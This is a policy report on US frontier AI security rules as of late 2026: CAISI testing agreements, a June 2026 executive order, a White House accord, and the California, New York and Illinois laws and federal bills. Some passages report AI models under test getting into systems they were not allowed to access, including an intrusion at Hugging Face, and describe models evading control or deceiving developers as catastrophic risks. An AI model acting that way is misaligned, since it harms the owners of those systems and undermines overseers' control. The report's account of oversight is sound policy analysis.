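# Federal AI security standards in the United States: red teaming, security, liability and the state laws they would replace

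## What the federal government requires of AI developers today

A federal AI security standard would be a national rule on how the companies that build the most capable AI models must test them, guard them against theft and answer for the harm they cause. As of December 2026 the United States does not have one. It has voluntary testing agreements with companies, a June 2026 executive order that invites developers to show the government certain models before release, and a two-page accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September. None of these carries a penalty. Developers' binding duties come mostly from a few states and from laws that apply to every business, such as negligence law.

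### Models, weights and tests

An AI model like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude is a very large file of numbers called weights. To train it, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Training takes a great deal of money and computing power, but the finished file is easy to copy. Anyone who copies it has the model and can often remove the developer's restrictions. Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights on their own servers and sell access to the models.

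A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Lawmakers need a firmer definition, and they usually set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations of computing power used in training. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress instead uses a definition based on ability, under which frontier models "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and concedes that this is a moving benchmark. The choice matters because a developer can work out the computing power on its own before training begins, but somebody has to test a model to learn whether it has crossed a threshold of ability.

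An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluator might give a model a hundred programs with known security flaws and count how many it breaks into. Red teaming is an adversarial evaluation in which testers attack the model or its safeguards to find out what harm it can do or be made to do. For example, they might try to coax a model into explaining how to culture a pathogen when it would normally refuse. Safeguards can hide a model's dangerous capabilities, so testing the product as sold may reveal little about what someone who stole the weights could do with the model.

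### Statutes, executive orders and promises

A statute is a law that Congress enacts. It can bind private companies, set penalties and give an agency the power to enforce them, and it stays in force until Congress changes it, a court strikes it down or it expires by its own terms. An executive order is an instruction from the President to the executive branch. It binds agencies, but it can bind a private company only where a statute already gives the President or an agency power over that company. The next President can revoke it without Congress.

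A voluntary commitment is weaker still, because a company can stop keeping it. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a business that deceives consumers, and has treated broken public promises as deception. But that power covers false statements, so it does not apply to a dangerous model whose developer made no promises about it.

The only federal reporting duty that AI developers have had rested on an executive order, so the next president could end it by revoking the order. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report to the Commerce Department. They had to describe their training runs, how they protected the model weights and the results of their red-team tests. The order set no score that a model had to reach and gave no agency a new power to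 stop a release. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025, according to Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, and the reporting duty ended.

### Testing by agreement: CAISI

The Commerce Department has a body that tests frontier models. It began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards laboratory. In 2025, SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, reported that the department had renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and adjusted its priorities so that it could serve as industry's main point of contact in government. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Commerce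 Department is now making that change in its communications, and the center's official NIST page is now headed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The center is still industry's point of contact, and it still works by agreement with developers.

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI joined on May 5, 2026. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes how the testing works. Developers let CAISI evaluate models before and after public release. They frequently provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure what a model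 can do, not just how often it refuses. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and some of the testing can happen in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

This access is substantial, and probably more than a hostile company would give under compulsion without disputing its scope. But a developer may decline to sign, and no one has to act on a bad result. NIST's announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements".

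The center is also poorly funded and has struggled to keep a director. Garance Burke's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lasted days in April, the next lasted a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. The center has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials told Burke that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will let political staff soften findings, while others think that closeness to the President could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. A bill that sends mandatory testing through CAISI would need to account for these problems.

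### The executive order of June 2026

The Trump administration had resisted AI oversight until it became alarmed by Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Much of the order concerns the government's own computers. It tells agencies to harden their systems and to set up, with industry, a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws, and it tells the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Developers come in at the third section, in which Trump gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. It was to work roughly like this:

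1. A developer with a new model can ask the government whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold and decides, in consultation with other officials, on the basis of a classified benchmarking process.
2. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners".
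3. The developer and the government together choose those trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The second step calls for access for at most 30 days before the first release to outside partners, which may come well before the public launch. A developer that offered access for two days would satisfy the wording. Press accounts often shorten the step to "30 days before release", which omits both that the 30 days are a maximum and that they end at the partner release.

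The benchmark covers only "advanced cyber capabilities." The order has no test for whether a model helps with biological or chemical weapons or acts against its operators' instructions. It does not mention CAISI, which tests for national security risks by agreement, though the lead agencies must consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, among other officials.

The order sets no consequences for a developer that refuses. It imposes no fine or waiting period and gives the government no power to hold a model back after a worrying result. Trump also included a clause under which nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory system of licensing or preclearance. According to a legal analysis at Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created such a system without an existing statute to rely on or a new one from Congress, and the order cites no existing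 statute.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework on August 3, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House presented it to companies the next day but has not released the document, so outsiders know about it from people who attended or heard about the meeting. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, though her source said that nobody had clearly defined either condition. Officials reportedly asked for versions as close to launch as possible instead of early checkpoints. During the review, the model is to be kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's own employees may face limits on using it. The framework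 appears not to cover open-weight models, which would exclude the Chinese releases that worry Washington most.

If the account of near-launch versions is right, a review might start only after a company has used the model internally for months, since that use can begin long before the company has anything close to a finished product.

A coalition of 28 organizations asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include groups that seldom agree, such as Public Citizen, Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute. They accept that some parts may need to stay secret, but they object that a rulebook known only to the largest companies favors those companies, and that Congress cannot turn it into law without reading it. By then, the NSA's deputy director had publicly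 discussed the agency's part in the program without naming the participants (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). In mid-October, the public still did not know which models the framework covers or who may see it, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

### Whether a developer can really refuse

Some observers think "voluntary" no longer means much. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which made both unavailable to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a chaotic federal ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the company received what Axios called a green light for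 a broad launch. The Center for American Progress concludes that these steps amount to licensing without a statute. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who favors free markets, told Nolan much the same.

The episode is good evidence that the government has leverage and will use it, but weaker evidence that it will punish a developer for declining the framework. The export controls cannot have been a punishment for staying out of the framework, because they came about seven weeks before the agencies finished it. Anthropic was also already in a separate dispute with the Pentagon. OpenAI complied with a request, so nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused.

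The legal basis was also doubtful. A contributor to the Harvard Law Review's blog called the export regulations a strained fit for restricting a model in this way, partly because in May 2025 the administration rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list. A developer that refuses today therefore faces no penalty set out in advance, but some risk of an improvised one. For a company planning a launch, that uncertainty may be worse than a clear rule.

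### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Over the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that models under test had got into systems they should not have accessed. On September 29 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists Musk under xAI, while later White House statements cover him under SpaceX.

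According to Mascellino, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They are to cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
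2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of the above and sees that the company fixes what they find.

The accord reaches further than the June order in some respects. It covers biology and chemistry as well as hacking, and it applies during training, while the order's framework covers models close to release. It is also the first of these federal arrangements to bring in an outside auditor. But it is only a promise. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly on standards and left open the possibility that Congress or an agency might turn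 the measures into law.

It also covers only the six companies that signed, and no single group of companies has agreed to everything the federal government asks. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign. Meta and Nvidia signed but are not among the five companies in CAISI's announcements of August 2024 and May 2026.

The September text had no dates. The White House created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which formally adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. On December 3 its members met the six companies and agreed on the following, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, set out from the White House's statement:

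| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check that the company is keeping to the Accord |

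The last line is less firm than the others. The White House said the companies "will aim to have" the committee meet by that day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

A company that misses these deadlines breaks no law and owes no fine. As of early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies, ABC News reported. Companies are supposed to hire auditors by December, but the audits have no completion deadline, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. The companies will also choose and pay their own auditors.

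The hardest problem to fix is the lack of a definition of an adequate control. The January milestone is for "minimum internal standards", but no published federal text specifies the minimum. Suppose a company's control against unintended hacking is a filter that catches six attempts in ten. An auditor can confirm that the filter runs and catches that share, but the Accord has no standard for deciding whether that is good enough for a model that can break into a hospital network. Two signatories could both pass while running very different risks. A statute that copied the four layers and added fines would have the same problem.

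### The three gaps

No federal statute requires developers to evaluate or red-team a model, before or after release. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted law as of August 3, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. That act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of notice. It does not address how developers test models. Steptoe says the list is selective, so other enacted laws may be missing from it, but dozens of the bills it includes have only been introduced, and very few have passed even one chamber.

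The second gap is security. No federal statute sets a general standard for how well a developer must guard a frontier model against a foreign intelligence service, a criminal group or its own staff. Developers have commercial reasons to protect their weights, and those that sell to the military take on specific obligations by contract. The Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies in May 2026 to put their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), but contract rules for such work bind only the companies that sign them.

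Congress has also not passed a liability statute for AI, so a person harmed by a model has to fit the claim into older law, mostly state law that judges developed for negligence and defective products. States have begun to legislate on red teaming, security and liability. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that, according to Morrison Foerster (2025), seeks to discourage state AI rules and directs his advisers to work with Congress on a uniform federal framework that would displace them. Congress has not enacted that framework, and state laws remain the closest thing the country has to a standard.

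## What California, New York and Illinois require

Three states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. New York and Illinois took most of their text from California's law. All three laws require large developers to write, publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risk, but let each developer decide what to commit to in its plan.

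Only California's law, SB 53, is in force so far. It took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, most provisions of Illinois's SB 315 take effect that same day, and the requirements for the plan and an outside audit take effect a year later.

### SB 1047 and the retreat from it

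California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, hire outside auditors every year and keep the ability to shut a model down promptly, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. It also covered developers' liability for harm, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts among its most controversial provisions.

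State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53 the next year. The bill has no shutdown requirement, no compulsory audit and no new liability for harm. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

New York narrowed its law in a similar way. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred some model releases outright, as the Carnegie Endowment noted at the time. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing on changes with the legislature, but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On March 27, 2026, she signed the amending bill, which repeals the original article and puts a new one in its place. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the changes as aligning the act with California's.

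### Whom the laws cover

The definitions in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law, appear almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

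Most of the duties fall on large developers. A smaller frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clause in each law applies only to large developers. A laboratory with billions of dollars in investment and $100 million in revenue would therefore have to publish a release report in all three states, but none of the laws sets a fine if it doesn't.

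The plans and reports concern catastrophic risk, which the three laws define narrowly. A single incident must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and the model must contribute to it in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
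- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A model that denies people loans unfairly or gives a teenager dangerous advice falls outside these laws, however many people it harms.

### The plan and the release report

The plan is the frontier AI framework. A large developer must publish one on its website and describe in it how it approaches ten things:

1. Using national and international standards and industry best practice.
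2. Setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them.
3. Applying safeguards in response to those assessments.
4. Reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company.
5. Using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards.
6. Updating the framework itself.
7. Protecting unreleased model weights against theft or tampering, including by insiders.
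8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents.
9. Running internal governance that makes all this happen.
10. Managing the risks of its own internal use of its models, including that a model gets around oversight.

The second document, the transparency report, is due by the time a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

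The laws don't require a transparency report for a model that a company uses only internally, because they define a release as making the model available to a third party for use. For internal use, large developers send the state a confidential summary of any risk assessment they have made, by default every three months. In California a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by writing to the state, but in New York the state office has to agree to it.

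Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

### A duty to keep a promise

None of the three laws requires red teaming. The closest requirement is the second item on the list, that a developer describe how it sets and assesses thresholds. The developer can choose the thresholds, the tests and the score at which it would hold a model back. It can also release a model that does badly on those tests, if its framework allows it.

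Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will spend 300 hours attacking each new model with its safeguards removed, but gives them only 200. It has broken the California law. A rival that promises to give each model a questionnaire in-house, and does so, has probably complied, though it has learned far less about its model. The Attorney General could argue that such a thin framework is not a "compliant document", but SB 53 sets few standards for judging that. New York's drafters seem to have noticed the problem. Their version of the clause requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California's requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them.

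A developer can also lower its own standards without anyone's permission. When it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the change can come before the explanation.

A law of this kind therefore rewards cautious promises, which is awkward in a safety law, but more prescriptive rules can go out of date. A test that legislators wrote into a statute in 2024 would have been easy for the models of 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The Carnegie Endowment's October 2025 analysis of SB 53 similarly described a flexible framework that companies can fill in as they establish best practices.

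SB 53 also adds a duty to follow a published framework. Much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. But a large developer that stops following its framework now risks a penalty, and one that rewrites its framework must publicly explain the change.

### Whistleblowers

SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If a worker shows in court that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing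 evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

The weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this narrow eligibility to late amendments. An engineer who maintains training servers and discovers a danger is probably not covered. That engineer can still report a violation of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law, but SB 53 contains few rules, and the general law's protection may not extend to reporting a danger that breaks none of them.

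Illinois uses the same narrow definition, but its existing Whistleblower Act protects any employee who tells a government agency about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. SB 315 adds protection for good-faith reports of violations of the new AI law. The engineer would therefore be better protected in Illinois than in California. New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so workers there depend on the state's general labor law.

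SB 315 also contains a cross-reference error that a federal drafter should avoid copying. Its public-records exemption for whistleblowers' reports refers to reports made under Section 30 of the act, but the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20.

### Enforcement, filings and the Illinois audit

In California, developers send their incident reports and internal-use summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. The maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and negligible for the largest developers. The total could be higher if a court counted each day or each document as a separate violation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a draft federal bill, notes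 that the state laws do not clearly cap penalties for a continuing breach.

New York and Illinois keep the $1 million maximum for a first violation and raise it to $3 million for later ones. Their attorneys general also bring the lawsuits, and both acts bar private lawsuits based on a violation.

New York creates an office inside its Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office can write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements, a power that no California agency has under SB 53. Illinois gives the work to its Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, together with the Attorney General.

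Both states also require a disclosure statement, which covers the company's names, offices, main owners and contact people. In New York, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. This requirement is weaker than a license because the statement has no section on safety, and neither act lets the state reject a statement because a model is dangerous. A developer that fails to file owes $1,000 a day. Developers who file pay the cost of running the program.

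*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and identifies the yearly independent audit as the law's significant step beyond the California and New York laws. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor with no financial interest in it, give the auditor access to unredacted material, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the findings within 30 days of receiving them.

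The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and reports. In the example above, the auditor would catch the developer that promised 300 hours of attacks and delivered 200, and would pass the one with the questionnaire. The auditor can recommend better ways to comply, but the act does not require the auditor to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

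### How far the laws conflict

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 2025; amendments March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 |
| Large frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
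| Framework | Ten topics | Same ten, "in detail" | Same ten |
| Report at release | Yes | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Disclosure filing | No | Every two years, plus a share of the state's costs | Every year, plus a share of the state's costs |
| Whistleblower section | Yes, for risk staff | No | Yes, for risk staff, with a wider general law |
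| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| General power to write further rules | No | Yes | No |
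| Federal rule can replace the state's | For incident reports only | For incident reports only, with copies to the state | For the whole act, if the federal rule requires equivalent audits |

No state in the table forbids what another requires. A developer can meet the main duties in all three states by writing one detailed framework, reporting incidents within 72 hours, hiring an auditor and filing two forms. The audit, the forms and the shorter deadline are most of what goes beyond California's law. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, also finds the laws very similar in scope and substance, with the audit as the prominent exception. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the California and New York frameworks identical, which is a slight overstatement. They cover the same topics, but the phrase "in detail" may turn out to matter.

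Lawyers nonetheless describe the situation in opposite ways. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and says they have in effect created a national compliance standard, because developers run the same models everywhere. Levi and colleagues see an addition to an emerging patchwork. Patchwork is a better description of state AI law in general, which also covers chatbots, hiring and much else, than of these three statutes. Local rules will not add much variation either, because California bars its cities and counties from passing their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

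The three states' laws could still come into conflict despite their shared wording. Their attorneys general may disagree about what counts as a material change or an adequate description. New York's office could add reporting duties that the other states lack. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model and developer. If California's legislature dropped the 10^26 threshold and the other states kept it, a company could be a frontier developer in one state but not another. SB 53 does direct the department to align with a federal definition where one exists and suits the law's purposes.

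### Other states

No fourth state appears to have joined California, New York and Illinois, the only three AEI counted in October 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares several state bills as of June 2026, including Michigan's House Bill 4668 and a Massachusetts Senate bill, neither of which had become law. It finds that the most demanding proposals failed to gain support, while modest ones that mirror industry practice passed. SB 1047 and the first RAISE bill fit that pattern.

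Earlier versions of Virginia's SB 384 would have licensed independent verification organizations, private bodies that judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the version enacted in 2026 only directs a legislative commission to study the idea and places no duty on developers.

### The first year of SB 53

There is little evidence about how SB 53 has worked, partly because the law exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymized summary of incidents until January 1, 2027, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many incidents, if any, developers have reported.

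The published documents are easier to find but harder to attribute to the law. The legislature found that the major developers had already been publishing frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Since the release report can be part of a system card, a developer that already published good system cards could comply without publishing anything that looked new. Moses, who argues for stronger rules, complains that these disclosures are still mostly the developers' own accounts, which he says consistently underestimate threats. A redaction rule and a ban on false statements do not fully address that complaint, because a developer can report accurately on weak tests.

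The best-known test of SB 53 came over the summer, when OpenAI's models were involved in an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the intrusion. The law's definition of an incident helps explain why. Broadly, an event counts only if someone dies or is hurt, if a catastrophe occurs, or if a model deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A model can break into another company's computers without any of these happening.

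Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the incident in August and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The department says it is also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws. The Attorney General could still seek a penalty under SB 53 if OpenAI's framework promised safeguards that the company did not apply. He appears not to have brought a penalty case against any developer under SB 53 so far, so no court has interpreted the law's main terms.

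*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, is the fullest defense of the law's approach. It argues that a government that regulates early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence, as companies design their own practices and the state checks their claims. The contributors are well informed but not entirely detached. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and an adviser to the project now works at OpenAI.

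Even so, they list some basic questions as still open, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incoming incident information. They also want a stronger system of outside evaluation and better reporting of serious incidents. After a year, the state is still developing its part of "trust but verify," although the companies' part is in operation.

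In September, Governor Newsom ordered California agencies to speed up implementation of two newly signed laws on auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, though neither requires developers to undergo an audit, as Moses points out. On November 18, the state published recommendations that go well beyond SB 53. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set baseline standards itself, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The shutdown power and the mandatory outside checks resemble provisions of the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

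These are recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. But Bonta and a state senator have also introduced a bill to slow AI development. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes the bill as enacting "speed limits". A California bill ordinarily takes effect the January after it passes unless two-thirds of legislators vote to make it urgent, so a law passed in 2027 might not take effect until 2028. If California adopts binding safety standards, the three state laws will differ on far more than an audit and two forms.

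## The federal proposals and which developers they would cover

Members of Congress have written several bills that would put federal duties on frontier developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a plan. None of the bills has become law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### The bills in Congress

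Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy and bar developers from releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they take part.

The main House proposal began as a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act in early June 2026. It ran to 269 pages and had titles on the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would also have written CAISI into statute. Roll Call's *Bipartisan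 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have displaced some state laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. The sponsors had spent seven weeks revising it and had narrowed its effect on state laws, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. The changes persuaded Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, to support the bill. But Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would still displace state safeguards. ARI also objects that it gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation, although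 the June draft had included a section to protect them.

H.R. 9925 appears to be still in committee. As of September 9, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action after the day of introduction, when the House referred the bill to its commerce and science committees. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September.

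Newer texts have since overtaken it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious frontier bills as of December 4:

- Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who had released an outline on November 19, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).
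- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. The FRONTIER thresholds below come from the July bill.

### The companies' plans

OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal framework, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, in June 2026. Its main requirements are evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and a "procurement gate", which presumably makes compliance a condition of selling to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objects that these requirements rely on methods and documents that do not yet exist. For example, developers cannot publish comparable results until someone has chosen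 the tests. A bill based on the blueprint would therefore need to specify who must produce these methods and documents, and by when.

Anthropic released its Advanced AI Framework the same month. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, developers would have to test their models, publish a safety framework and regular risk reports, and use an independent evaluator. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the government could block risky models, and that Congress should replace state law only with federal rules that are at least as strict.

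Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026) sets out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

1. Developers assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
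2. Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A "speed limit" prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. One option is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build its successors.
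5. Legislation moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

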